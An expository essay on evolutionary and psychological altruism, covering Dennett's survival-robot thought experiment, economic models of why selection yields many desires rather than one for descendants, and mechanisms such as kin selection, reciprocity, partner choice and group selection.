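In the ordinary sense, an altruist is someone who wants another person's well-being for its own sake. This is psychological altruism. The opposing view, psychological egoism, holds that everything people ultimately desire is self-interested. Biologists use the word "altruism" differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when it increases the expected number of offspring of others and reduces its own. This is evolutionary altruism, and it doesn't require any intention to help.

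In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that evolutionary altruism does not imply psychological altruism, or vice versa. A worker honeybee spends her life feeding the queen's young and usually has none of her own, but few people would say that she wants the larvae to be happy. Similarly, a man who drained malarial swamps purely for the pay, and never found the time to start a family, would be an evolutionary altruist because he saved other people's children at a cost to his own reproduction, even if he did not care about anyone he saved.

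Conversely, a mother who feeds her baby because she wants it to thrive is a psychological altruist but usually not an evolutionary one, because a surviving child raises her fitness. The two kinds can also occur together. For example, a couple who can afford to raise only one child might adopt an orphan out of love and have no children of their own.

Some biologists define evolutionary altruism more narrowly. Rosas (2007), in *Beyond the Sociobiological Dilemma*, requires a net loss to the genes behind the behaviour as well as to the individual. The honeybee would not count under this definition, because the queen's young are her relatives and are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist Robert Trivers had this in mind when he wrote that evolutionary models of altruism are designed to take the altruism out of it. The narrower definition excludes some behaviours but, like the broader one,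 does not refer to motives.

A motive can be aimed at something other than fitness without being kind. In the eighteenth century, Bishop Joseph Butler observed that a person who wants revenge may simply want someone else to suffer. This desire is neither self-interested nor a desire for anyone's well-being. Evolution may help to explain why people are vindictive, even though a vindictive person is thinking about an enemy rather than about having descendants.

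Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argue that the kind of altruism a desire involves depends partly on the desire's source. As the *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* entry explains, they distinguish desires produced by mechanisms that evolved only to benefit the individual from desires with other sources. Their main example of such a mechanism is learning through reward. A boy whose parents praise him for sharing may come to want his friends to be happy, even when nobody is there to praise him. Piccinini and Schulz would say that this desire has a trace of egoism, because he has it only as a result of being better off himself, but they still class it as "non-classical" altruism. Calling it altruism seems right, because he now cares about his friends' happiness itself, even though he came to do so through praise.

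### Selfish genes and selfish people

The biologist Richard Dawkins popularised the phrase "the selfish gene", which means that genes spread when their effects lead to more copies of them, even at the expense of other genes or of the organism. A gene has no motives, so it cannot literally be selfish. A gene that made parents devoted to their children could still be "selfish" in Dawkins's sense, if it spread through the children who survived because of that devotion.

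Even if every act of kindness had helped to spread the genes of the person who performed it, this would not show that kind people are secretly thinking about themselves. It is still easy to infer selfish people from selfish genes. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed," but nothing about the genes supports this view.

Rosas finds a related confusion in writers who do believe in human kindness. Dawkins wrote that humans alone can "rebel against the tyranny of selfish replicators" and deliberately cultivate disinterested altruism. The evolutionary biologist George Williams asked how a process that maximises selfishness could produce an organism that sometimes practises charity towards strangers. Rosas argues that talk of rebellion makes sense only if selfish genes would otherwise produce selfish people. On his reading, Dawkins and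 Williams assumed that anyone who really cares about others must lose fitness by doing so, which parental love shows is false.

Dawkins may have been thinking of kindness to strangers, which is harder to explain than parental love. But "rebellion" is a misleading word for such kindness, even if it lowers fitness. The adoptive couple do not have to overcome a wish to spread their genes before they can love their child.

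### Whose goals does Dennett's robot have?

Dawkins also described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this idea into a thought experiment in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than 400 years. You could build it into a fixed installation in a well-chosen spot, but you couldn't move it if someone decided to put a motorway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move.

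You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own decisions. It must find energy, recognise danger and change its plans when conditions change. If other people have had the same idea, it will also have to compete with their robots for fuel, or form alliances with them. You build it only to keep you alive, but it will form other goals along the way, some of which may turn out badly for you. Another robot might even persuade it to give up its mission for some other cause.

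Whether the robot has your goals or its own depends on how you built it. You might give it the single goal of keeping you alive and have it check every plan against that goal. If it found out that you had died in the capsule, it would have no reason to keep collecting fuel. Or you might give it a liking for sunlight, a dislike of floods and an attachment to reliable allies, because a robot with these drives would probably keep you safe. Humans are much more like this second robot, which might go on looking for sunlight and helping its allies long after your death. Your wish to reach 2401 would explain why it wanted these things, but it would want them for their own sake.

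Dennett was mainly interested in what makes a mental state *about* anything. Philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor held that a machine's states have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas human thoughts have meaning of their own. Dennett replied that humans are in effect artefacts too, since natural selection designed them as survival machines for genes. If a robot's goals are only borrowed from its builder, ours should be borrowed from our genes, which cannot think. He concluded that no mind has meaning that isn't derived from something else. But he also said that people's interests as they see them may diverge from the interests of their genes, and this holds whichever side is right about meaning.

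Dennett acknowledges that the comparison fails at one point, because the robot's builder planned ahead and wanted something, and natural selection did neither. A robot that abandoned its sleeper would be letting down someone who had plans for it, and people who use contraception are not.

Dennett's view is a problem for the idea that each motive has a definite content. A frog will snap at a lead pellet thrown past it. Dennett thinks there may be no fact that settles whether the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly or correctly detected a small dark moving thing. It may be similarly unclear whether a sweet tooth is a desire for sugar or for a certain taste. But this uncertainty does not make it plausible that the frog is after gene copies. Every adaptation spread by leaving more gene copies, so if that were enough to fix what a motive is about, hunger, fear and love would all be about the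 same thing.

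## Why selection produces many desires instead of one for descendants

A creature that wanted only descendants would still do much of what people do. It would eat, because it couldn't reproduce if it starved, and it would keep its friends for as long as they were useful. But it would give up sweets once they harmed its health, and it would use contraception only to space out its children. It seems that such a creature would leave more descendants than people do, so it is puzzling that selection gave people so many separate desires.

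One explanation is that animals had pleasures and pains long before any of them could reason about descendants, and selection could only modify what was already there. Economists offer another, arguing that a creature with limited information leaves more descendants if it has many desires than if it has a single desire for descendants.

### Reward came before reasoning

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why human brains don't check whether sex could lead to a child before making it enjoyable. He thinks a creature with a single desire is possible in principle. In reply to the objection that an animal without a separate drive to eat would starve, he says that an animal that values reproduction will eat because it knows that starving animals do not reproduce. It could also do without a drive for curiosity if it knew that ancestors who explored for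 no particular reason had left more descendants.

His explanation for why humans are not like this begins with the order in which abilities evolved. For millions of years, animals learned by reward. An animal cannot work out that food eaten in autumn will become fat, that the fat will keep it alive through the winter, and that it can then mate in spring. But if fatty food tastes good, the animal can learn which prey to look for. When hominids began to reason about means and ends in general, they reasoned about how to get the things they already enjoyed, which was a fairly small change. Replacing those pleasures with a desire for fitness, and a store of knowledge about how to achieve it, would have meant rebuilding the brain all at once, which selection cannot do.

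Some evidence supports this order. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, also assumes that preferences came before high intelligence. He notes that the brain's reward centres lie in ancient structures, while deliberate decisions depend on the frontal lobes, which grew much larger in humans more recently. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, cite research that traces opioid receptors, which are involved in pleasure, back at least 450 million years. Dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation and learning, occurs even in fruit flies and sea snails, but it has many other functions, so its presence does not show that these animals feel pleasure.

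Yudkowsky also points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. This explains why nobody before then wanted inclusive fitness as such, but selection could have favoured a desire for something simpler, such as many healthy grandchildren. People already knew what grandchildren were, and a person who wanted them above all else would often have done what was best for their fitness. We still need to explain why this desire does not govern all the others.

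Selection may have produced many desires partly because it is hard to know what leads to grandchildren. Yudkowsky says that a creature that tried to maximise its fitness without detailed knowledge of what causes reproductive success would fail. Economists have turned this point into a separate explanation, with models in which lack of knowledge alone is enough for selection to favour desires other than the desire for descendants.

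### The accept-or-reject model

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that selection can adjust a taste much more easily than it can provide knowledge. If some people like carrots a little more than others, selection will favour whichever strength of liking leaves the most descendants, however complicated the reasons. Inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would be much harder to evolve. Individuals could not learn this for themselves either, because it takes too long to discover by trial and error how a nutrient affects the chance of a healthy birth.

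In their model, an agent, which could be a person or an animal, makes a single decision. It can accept or reject an option, such as a meal that is dangerous to obtain. It then either succeeds, by surviving long enough to reproduce, or fails. The model works as follows, with the letters changed so that the same ones can serve for other models:

1. The agent succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. The true advantage of accepting is D = p − q, so the agent does best if it accepts whenever D is above zero.
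2. The agent cannot observe D. It sees signs of danger or of hunger to come, and uses them to estimate p and q. The difference between its two estimates is d.
3. Economists use "utility" for a number that measures how much an agent values something. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. The act of accepting has a utility of its own, a. If a is zero, the agent eats only in order to reproduce. If a is positive, it also likes eating for its own sake.
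4. Accepting therefore has an expected utility that is a + d higher than rejecting. The agent accepts if a + d is above zero.

Agents differ in a, and selection favours the value that leads to the most successes. To find this value, consider the occasions on which an agent is undecided, because d is exactly −a. If accepting would be an advantage on average on those occasions, agents with a slightly larger a would accept and succeed more often. If it would be a disadvantage, agents with a slightly smaller a would do better. At the best value of a, the true advantage must therefore average zero on the occasions when d = −a. (This assumes that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true advantage on average.) In symbols:

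E(D | d = −a) = 0

It follows that a = 0 is best when D averages zero on the occasions when the agent thinks the two options are equally good. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that it is optimal to attach utility to outcomes alone "if and generically only if the agent processes his signals flawlessly". An agent can process its signals flawlessly and still often be wrong, because it may draw the right conclusions from poor evidence. The word "generically" excludes coincidences. For example, a = 0 would still be best for an agent that happened to misjudge every option except the borderline ones.

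### How a helpful desire becomes harmful

Suppose an agent always underestimates the advantage of eating by 0.10, so that d = D − 0.10. If it does not like eating for its own sake, it will refuse meals that would slightly improve its chances. A liking of a = 0.10 exactly cancels the error, because a + d then equals D, and the agent always chooses correctly.

Now suppose its descendants learn to estimate the advantage accurately, so that d = D, but inherit the same liking. They will eat whenever D is above −0.10, even when D is below 0 and eating lowers their chance of success.

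| True advantage of eating (D) | Estimate too low, no liking (a = 0) | Estimate too low, liking (a = 0.10) | Estimate accurate, liking (a = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | eats | eats | eats |
| 0.04 | refuses (mistake) | eats | eats |
| −0.04 | refuses | refuses | eats (mistake) |
| −0.15 | refuses | refuses | refuses |

If every value of D between −0.5 and 0.5 is equally likely, an agent with low estimates and no liking for food makes the wrong choice one time in ten, and each mistake lowers its chance of success by 0.05 on average. The liking prevents these mistakes, which adds five successes for every thousand agents. Once the estimates are accurate, the liking causes mistakes just as often and results in five fewer successes per thousand. Selection would then favour a weaker liking, but the change would take many generations. In the meantime, agents would knowingly eat meals that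 were bad for them, as people do with sugar.

### Which errors matter

Real agents are unlikely to make the same error every time. Samuelson and Swinkels show that the best liking for an agent to have depends on its errors in borderline cases, which may be very different from its average error.

Suppose a meal that the agent rates at d has a true advantage of 0.05 + 0.5d on average. A meal rated at 0.40 is then worth only 0.25 on average, so if most meals are like this, the agent usually overestimates the value of eating. But a meal rated at −0.10 is worth zero on average, so the agent underestimates it. The best liking is again a = 0.10, which corrects the decision about borderline meals and doesn't affect attractive ones, because the agent would have eaten those anyway.

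The liking should be stronger when the agent's judgement is less informative. If the true advantage averages 0.05 + 0.05d, the best value of a is 1. An estimate can never be lower than −1, so the agent will accept almost regardless of its estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can put off blinking for only a few seconds. People seldom have reliable evidence that not blinking would be a good idea.

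Conversely, an agent does not need a separate liking for something whose value it already understands. If it likes sex and knows that courtship leads to sex, it will court even if it does not enjoy courtship for its own sake. Similarly, people can want money as a means to other things because they can see what it buys.

Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the agent must interpret all signs by the same rule, so selection cannot improve its beliefs and instead gives it likings to make up for their errors. In one of their examples, p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the agent can observe it perfectly. q is always one-third, but the agent's sign about q is random and worthless. An agent that takes both signs at face value, and has no liking for the option, succeeds 50% of the time. The best liking, a = 1/3, raises this to about 52.5%. An agent that knew to ignore the worthless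 sign would succeed about 55.6% of the time.

The model therefore depends heavily on the assumption of a single rule. Samuelson and Swinkels admit this is unrealistic, but they think any brain must have far fewer rules than there are situations to judge. This seems right, but we can't infer from it how large people's errors are or which desires make up for them.

### Fitness plus a liking for the act

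In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a 2012 draft marked "preliminary", Rayo and Robson describe a case in which likings can make up completely for what an individual does not know. They distinguish between two kinds of information. Some facts stay the same for many generations, such as fatty food being a good source of energy, so selection can shape people's tastes to fit them. Other facts are local and temporary, such as where the prey is today, and only the individual can observe them.

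Rayo and Robson describe "Nature" as choosing a utility function for the individual, much as a firm's owner might design a contract for a manager who knows more about daily business. They say this is a metaphor. Individuals inherit different utility functions, and those whose functions best promote their fitness come to dominate the population.

If individuals were born knowing the long-standing facts, the best utility function would be fitness itself. But nobody is born knowing, for example, that the match between her immune system and her mate's affects their children's health. Mates with compatible immune systems seem to smell good, so a woman can choose well without this knowledge. Selection could also, in principle, fix the right response to every local circumstance, making individuals automatons. Rayo and Robson think this is unrealistic too, because an intelligent animal can probably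 adapt to its surroundings more efficiently than one that needs an immense list of responses.

They therefore look for a utility function that reflects the long-standing facts and leaves the individual to take account of the local ones. Their theorem shows that this one works:

U = w + a(x)

Here w is fitness, the number of offspring adjusted for their quality, x is how much of something the individual does, and a(x) is the utility of doing that much of it. An individual who has this utility function and knows only the local facts will make exactly the same choice as someone who knows both kinds of fact and maximises expected fitness. The proof assumes, roughly, that doing more of something has diminishing returns, and that conditions which make one activity more worthwhile do the same for the others.

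Suppose there is an ideal amount of fat to eat, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from it. Ancestral experience suggests the ideal is 10 portions a week, while a man's own evidence suggests 2. Ancestral experience is three times as precise, so the best estimate gives it three times the weight, which comes to (3 × 10 + 2)/4, or 8 portions. If the man wanted only descendants, he would eat 2, since he knows nothing of his ancestors' experience. If he also has a taste for fat whose utility falls by three times the square of the distance from 10 portions, he will eat 8, because this is the best compromise between his taste and his own estimate of what is good for his fitness.

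By his own estimate, the man gives up some expected descendants to eat more fat. Rayo and Robson state the implication in slides from the same year: "we sacrifice offspring for other goods". But the man's estimate leaves out the evidence from his ancestors' experience. When that evidence is included, he can expect more descendants if he eats 8 portions than if he eats 2.

The man in this example still wants descendants as well as fat. The theorem does not establish how prominent the desire for descendants should be in people's minds, because fitness depends on what the individual does and on the conditions, and one can rewrite the formula in those terms without w. But Rayo and Robson also prove that fitness alone is not the best utility function, except by coincidence.

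Rayo and Robson's model implies that likings and fears should be strongest where ancestral experience is much more reliable than the individual's own judgement. They give the example of hikers on Baffin Island in Arctic Canada, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers. Each encounter with a river is less dangerous, but rivers are the greater danger overall because there are so many. In their view, hikers fear bears more because they hardly ever have a good reason to approach one, whereas they often have good reasons to cross a river and need to judge each case. Rayo and Robson also cite experiments in which monkeys with no inborn fear of snakes or flowers quickly learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey's fear, but were much harder to teach to fear flowers. These examples fit the model, but they also fit the simpler view that animals readily learn to fear whatever used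 to kill their ancestors.

### Learning from too few children

An individual might try to make up for missing knowledge by experimenting and repeating whatever led to more children. Robson objected in 2001 that nobody has enough children to learn from this way. In a stable population, each couple has on average only two children who survive to replace them.

Robson and Robalino illustrate the problem with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one offspring with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. An individual tries each option once, then commits to whichever produced more offspring, tossing a coin if they tie. A does better with probability 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9, so the individual commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9, or 2/3. One-third of individuals who experiment this way therefore commit to the worse option.

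Individuals with an inborn preference for A always choose it and have 5/3 offspring on average. The experimenters average 14/9, not counting any offspring from the trials. If the two types start out equally common and breed true, those who prefer A will outnumber the experimenters by about two to one after ten generations.

A person eats many more meals than she has children, so she can learn about food much faster. Robson's other 2001 paper, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, bases a model on this difference. An individual chooses repeatedly between two sources of food whose yields it does not know. The utility of each amount of food matches the rate at which that amount leads to offspring. The individual tries the sources in turn, keeps a running total of the difference in utility, and settles on one source once that source is far enough ahead. With many repetitions,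 this rule does as well as any rule could. Robson also proves that any rule that does equally well for every possible pair of sources must act as if it used the same utility function.

He compares such a utility function to the scores that Deep Blue, a chess computer, used to rate positions. One could work out how much a bishop is worth by analysing many complete games, but not from a single game. Similarly, an inherited taste for a food reflects the lives of many ancestors.

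Scores also require less information than fixed choices. Specifying the better food in every possible pair from a set of 100 would take 4,950 separate instructions. Scoring the foods would take only 100 scores and the ability to compare them.

### Objections to the economic models

In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher of economics Jack Vromen objects that Robson offers no evidence that our ancestors ever faced a problem like the choice between two unknown sources. Robson chose this problem because it was mathematically tractable.

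Vromen also doubts that the "simple" rule is simple, because an animal that follows it has to keep a running total over a long series of trials while doing other things. He thinks a more plausible rule for an early ancestor would be to stay with a food source if the last meal was satisfying enough and switch otherwise. An animal with this rule might switch back and forth forever, even with the right tastes. Vromen concludes that Robson takes the utility function for granted and actually explains why it is useful to be clever.

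This is a serious objection to Robson's explanation of why utility functions exist at all, but a weaker one to his explanation of why people want food as well as descendants. An individual who learns from children will have too few observations, even with the same memory as one who learns from meals. But Vromen also notes that Robson's arguments ignore culture. People can learn from their elders and from watching which of their neighbours' families do well, which would give them a larger sample than their own few children. It might still be hard to tell whether a family did well because of its diet or for some other reason.

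Robson compares individuals who have utility functions with automatons whose genes dictate every choice. Vromen's other main objection is that he sees no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with such automatons. The same goes for creatures that wanted only descendants. If such creatures never existed, proving that selection would have rejected them does not explain why there are none today. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that they do not model the evolutionary process itself. They also say that people may have this particular mechanism through a harmless historical accident, since other mechanisms could in principle have led to the same choices.

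Robson and Robalino repeat the argument about small samples in their 2025 paper, but they now rely more on neuroscience. They cite an experiment in which Stauffer, Lak and Schultz used two monkeys' choices between gambles to estimate how much the monkeys valued different amounts of juice. When the monkeys then received unexpected juice, the firing rates of their dopamine neurons rose with the amount in much the same way as the estimated values did. This suggests that something like utility exists in the brain and is more than an economist's way of describing choices. The experiment does not address Vromen's point about which problems our ancestors faced.

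Robson has also written a book with Larry Samuelson, *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, which includes a chapter on the evolution of utility functions. A bookseller listed its expected publication date as about 30 September 2026.

Selection might also favour other desires for reasons besides limited information. Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, report that when individuals know one another's preferences, selection works against those who care only about their own payoff in virtually all games. However, *Recent Developments in Evolution* raises the problem that mimics could gain by faking the preferences that others respond to.

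### Did the gap exist in ancestral conditions?

On either explanation, our ancestors wanted food and sex for their own sake long before anyone invented condoms, so in this sense the gap has always existed. The explanations differ over whether it left our ancestors with fewer descendants.

According to Yudkowsky, a creature that desired only descendants would be an obvious improvement in terms of fitness. In his example, women past menopause look after their grandchildren until the women become a net drain on the family, and then kill themselves. People did not behave like this even in ancestral conditions, so on his account human desires probably fell short of what was best for fitness from the start. Modern inventions such as contraception then made the gap much larger.

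Rayo and Robson's theorem, by contrast, implies that under ancestral conditions, hunter-gatherers with the right likings would have made the best choices possible with the information available, so there would have been no selection for a different design. The likings became a disadvantage only when conditions changed, and Rayo and Robson mention contraception in particular.

Samuelson and Swinkels take a position between these. In their model, likings are useful in ancestral conditions but leave some mistakes uncorrected, as in the example where the best liking achieves 52.5% and better knowledge would achieve 55.6%. They also argue that some of the conflict people feel between their desires was useful from the beginning. A hunter may be good at judging whether a hunt is too dangerous this week but bad at judging whether there will be a famine next year. If he likes meat too much, he will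 go on hunts that he rightly thinks are too dangerous. If he likes it less, he may leave meat uneaten because he wrongly thinks food will stay plentiful. He would do better if meat tempted him more strongly when it was in front of him, so that he felt worse for leaving it. People who put the cashews away before dinner may have inherited this kind of temptation. Samuelson and Swinkels deny that such temptation is simply the result of a mismatch between ancestral and modern conditions.

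Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare humans with different hypothetical creatures. Both sides expect that a creature that wanted only descendants, but knew no more than an ordinary hunter-gatherer, would do badly. Yudkowsky says it would fail, and in the economic models it would lose out to rivals with useful likings. The two sides disagree about a creature that also inherited its ancestors' knowledge. Yudkowsky thinks this creature would have been an improvement, and Samuelson and Swinkels accept that an agent who fully understood the world would do best with a single desire for descendants. In Rayo and Robson's model, the creature with inherited knowledge would have done no better than a hunter-gatherer with the right likings, because both would have made the same choices.

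The historical explanation seems enough to explain why people started out with many desires, but it explains less well why those desires stayed strong once people could reason. Selection could not have rebuilt the brain all at once, but it could have weakened hunger a little in each generation. If people had understood food well enough, and had wanted descendants enough to eat for that reason, weaker hunger would have done no harm and would sometimes have prevented mistakes. The economic models suggest that people did not understand food well enough for this.

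Knowledge of nutrition and conception has improved greatly within a few generations, too few for selection to have weakened the desires much. People today are therefore in much the same position as the agent whose estimates became accurate. Its liking for food stayed at 0.10 after the change, so it wanted food for its own sake throughout. The liking began to reduce its fitness only when the agent no longer needed it to correct its mistakes.

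## How concern for others can be favoured by selection

A liking for food mostly benefits the person who has it. Concern for others is harder to explain, because it leads people to give up time, food or safety for them. In the helping model described earlier, each helper gave up one offspring so that its partner could have three more. Helpers almost disappeared because they were no more likely than non-helpers to receive help.

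Biologists have proposed several mechanisms by which selection could favour helping others. In each, helping spreads only under a certain condition, which is usually not what the helper has in mind.

### Kin selection

Hamilton's argument about relatives leads to a simple condition, now known as Hamilton's rule. A gene for helping spreads if

rb > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is their relatedness. Both b and c count offspring.

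In the helping model, b is 3 and c is 1. If the animals help full siblings instead of random partners, r is one-half, so rb is 1.5 and helping spreads. Helping would not spread among half-siblings, for whom rb is 0.75, or among cousins, for whom rb is 0.375.

To see why the rule works, suppose the gene for helping is new and rare. An animal that has it probably got it from only one parent, and a full sibling has a one-half chance of getting it from the same parent. About half of the helpers therefore have a helper as their partner, while hardly any non-helpers do. Helpers leave 1.5 offspring on average, after subtracting the offspring they lose by helping, and non-helpers leave about 1. This difference stays the same as helpers become more common, because a helper's sibling is always 50 percentage points more likely to be a helper than a non-helper's sibling is.

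Kin selection can work in animals with no concept of kinship, such as the sterile worker ants cited in *Evolution of Cooperation*. In people, a tendency to love whoever they grew up with would direct most of their help to biological siblings, but it would also extend to an adopted brother, whose relatedness (r) is zero.

People may also follow an explicit moral rule for reasons unrelated to why selection maintains it. *To save or not to save your family member's life?* models when selection would maintain the rule that you should risk your life for your family if you want them to do the same for you. In the model, the rule's stability depends on how many family members with each genotype survive, even though the rule sounds like a bargain. A man who runs into a burning house because he has accepted this bargain saves the same number of people as one who runs in because he can't bear to lose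 his daughter.

### Reciprocity

Unrelated friends also help each other. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that selection can favour such help if the recipient is likely to return it.

Suppose two animals meet repeatedly, and at each meeting either can help the other. The helper loses 1 and the animal it helps gains 3. A reciprocator plays tit for tat, helping at the first meeting and then copying whatever its partner did last time. Two reciprocators each gain 2 per meeting. A cheat, which never helps, gains 3 from a reciprocator at the first meeting and nothing after that.

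If the chance of meeting again is always one-half, a pair meets twice on average. Two reciprocators then gain 4 each, more than the cheat's 3. If the chance is only one-quarter, they meet 1⅓ times on average and gain about 2.7 each, less than the cheat's 3. Reciprocating and cheating gain the same amount when the chance is one-third, which is the cost (c) divided by the benefit (b). In general, reciprocity can survive only if the chance of meeting again is at least c/b.

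This condition applies once reciprocators are common. A single reciprocator in a population of cheats helps at every first meeting and gets nothing back, so reciprocity has to start some other way, for example among a few reciprocators who live near each other. If one of two reciprocators accidentally fails to help, they may also retaliate against each other for a long time, and in computer simulations selection often favours more forgiving strategies.

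According to Curry's *Morality as Natural History* (2004), Trivers explained gratitude, guilt and the sense of fairness as adaptations for cooperation. Grateful people behave much like people who calculate what they will get back, except when they know they will get nothing back. A man who helped his neighbour only to get favours later would stop visiting once the neighbour was dying, whereas a grateful man would probably visit more often.

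Even seeing an animal return a favour is not enough to identify which rule it follows. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse*, a paper on reindeer that nurse one another's calves, distinguishes direct reciprocity, in which an animal helps those who helped it, from generalised reciprocity, in which an animal that has received help from anyone is more likely to help anyone else. An animal following the generalised rule does not need to remember who helped it.

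People also help those who have a reputation for helping others, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. In a simple model, this behaviour can survive if the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation is greater than c/b. It also requires a norm for deciding who deserves a good reputation. In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) let such norms compete in a model with selection both within and between groups. The norm that emerged gives a good reputation to anyone who helps a good individual or refuses to help a bad one, and a bad reputation to anyone who does the opposite.

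This is closer to moral judgement than gratitude is, because it involves judging how someone treated a third person. But people could follow the norm for different reasons. One person may refuse to help a swindler because she thinks he doesn't deserve it, which is still a reason to refuse when nobody is watching. Another may refuse only because her neighbours are watching.

### Partner choice

In the models of reciprocity, individuals cannot choose their partners, but in real life people can often leave a bad partner for a better one. In 2013, Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued that competition to be chosen as a partner explains the human sense of fairness.

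Suppose two people hunting together catch 10 portions of meat, while each would catch 2 alone. A fair hunter takes 5. A greedy hunter demands 7, and hunts alone whenever the other person refuses. If others accept his terms with probability a, he averages 7a + 2(1 − a), or 2 + 5a. This is less than 5 if a is below three-fifths. A greedy hunter therefore does worse than a fair one where people can easily find a fairer partner. An over-generous hunter who takes only 3 always has a partner but gets less meat than a fair hunter.

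However, the result depends on both hunters having similar alternatives. If one of them owns the only boat, the other may have to accept 3 portions, and partner choice would not favour an equal split.

Baumard, André and Sperber also explain why selection might produce people who care about fairness itself. Someone who is fair only when it helps his reputation will sometimes misjudge whether anyone is watching, and a single mistake may lose him many future partners. Wanting to be fair may therefore be the safest way to seem fair. If so, the desire to be fair evolved because it helped people attract partners, even though someone who has it is not trying to attract them.

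Being known to care about others can also change how a partner behaves. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews models in which individuals can see each other's preferences. Suppose two people work together, and each one's effort is worth more if the other works hard. Each has a fitness of (6 + y/2)x − x², where x is her own effort and y is her partner's. Two people who care only about their own fitness both choose an effort of 4, and each has a fitness of 16. Someone who gives her partner's fitness one-third as much weight as her own will work harder, at about 4.36. A selfish partner who can see this raises his effort to 4.09, because his work is now worth more. Her fitness is then 16.07, slightly higher than in a selfish pair. His is higher still, but while people like her are rare, few selfish people have such a partner.

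In other situations the same process favours spite. In Alger's example, two people fish in the same lake, and each one's effort leaves fewer fish for the other. Fitness is now (10 − y/2)x − x², and selfish pairs again choose an effort of 4 and each get a fitness of 16. A person who is willing to lose one unit of fitness to make his partner lose two will fish harder, at about 4.52. The partner cuts back to 3.87, and the spiteful person's fitness rises to 16.02. These models don't require people to be related, but people must be able to recognise one another's motives, so the problem of mimics mentioned earlier applies here too.

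### Selection between groups

Non-helpers do better than the helpers in their own group, but groups with many helpers may grow faster than groups with few. In *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson argued that competition between groups was important in the evolution of altruism.

Suppose the helping model has two groups of 100 animals, and each animal meets partners only from its own group. Group A has eighty helpers and group B has twenty.

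| | Helpers | Their offspring | Non-helpers | Their offspring | Share of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 192 | 20 | 68 | falls from 80% to 74% |
| Group B | 20 | 12 | 80 | 128 | falls from 20% to 9% |
| Both groups | 100 | 204 | 100 | 196 | rises from 50% to 51% |

Helpers become rarer in each group but more common overall, because group A leaves 260 offspring and group B only 140. If the groups then stayed separate, non-helpers would eventually take over both. Helpers keep gaining only if the groups split or mix in a way that keeps producing groups with very different shares of helpers.

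Hamilton's rule gives the same answer if r measures how much more likely helpers are than non-helpers to meet a helper. Helpers meet a helper 68% of the time and non-helpers do so 32% of the time, so r is 0.36. Multiplying r by the benefit of 3 gives 1.08, just above the cost. Many biologists therefore see kin selection and group selection as two ways of describing much the same process.

Other models let groups split when they reach a maximum size, and each split eliminates another group. In a simple version, where payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction and groups seldom split, helping spreads if b/c is greater than 1 plus the maximum group size divided by the number of groups. With a b/c of 3, helping would spread in a population of twenty groups of up to 10 animals, where the threshold is 1.5, but not in one of ten groups of up to 50, where the threshold is 6.

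Selection between groups could have favoured loyalty to one's companions, or a sense of duty to the group as a whole. It need not favour kindness in general, because a group can also outcompete its neighbours by attacking them. The same process might therefore produce people who are generous within their own group and hostile to outsiders.

### Gene-culture coevolution

People learn much of their behaviour from others, and what they learn can change which genes selection favours. This is called gene-culture coevolution. The standard example is dairy farming, which gave an advantage to people whose genes allowed them to digest milk as adults.

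Moral norms might have had a similar effect. Suppose a community expects hunters to share their meat and punishes those who don't. A hunter who hides his catch keeps 1 unit of fitness that he would lose by sharing, but he has a one-half chance of getting caught and losing 4. His expected loss from punishment is 2, so he does better to share. In general, sharing is better for him if the chance of getting caught times the penalty exceeds the fitness he would lose by sharing. After many generations under such norms, selection may have favoured people who learn the local rules quickly and feel guilty about breaking them.

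This explanation must also account for why anyone punishes, since punishing takes effort and may be dangerous. The burden is small once most people obey the norm, because punishment is rarely needed, but that does not explain how the norm became common.

The condition also doesn't require any benefit to others. In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishment can keep almost any behaviour in place, including behaviour that harms the group. If a community punished people for eating perfectly good fish, obeying would benefit the individual in the same way as sharing meat does. Competition between groups might eliminate the most harmful norms. But selection on individuals would have favoured a readiness to adopt local norms. A person brought up to share meat may care about hungry neighbours, or just about doing what is right.

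### Morality as a by-product

A rival view holds that morality is a by-product of general intelligence, and that selection never favoured moral judgement itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the biologist Francisco Ayala for this view. He held that morality follows from three abilities: foreseeing the consequences of actions, judging some things better than others, and choosing between courses of action. A person with these abilities can foresee that a neighbour's baby will starve, judge that this would be bad, and conclude that someone should feed the baby. Even without morality, these abilities would have been useful for making tools and planning hunts.

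On this view, moral judgement could even lower fitness, as long as intelligence raised it by more and selection could not easily produce intelligence without moral judgement. Others, such as the philosopher Jesse Prinz, think that cultures built moral rules out of emotions like anger and disgust, which people already had for other reasons.

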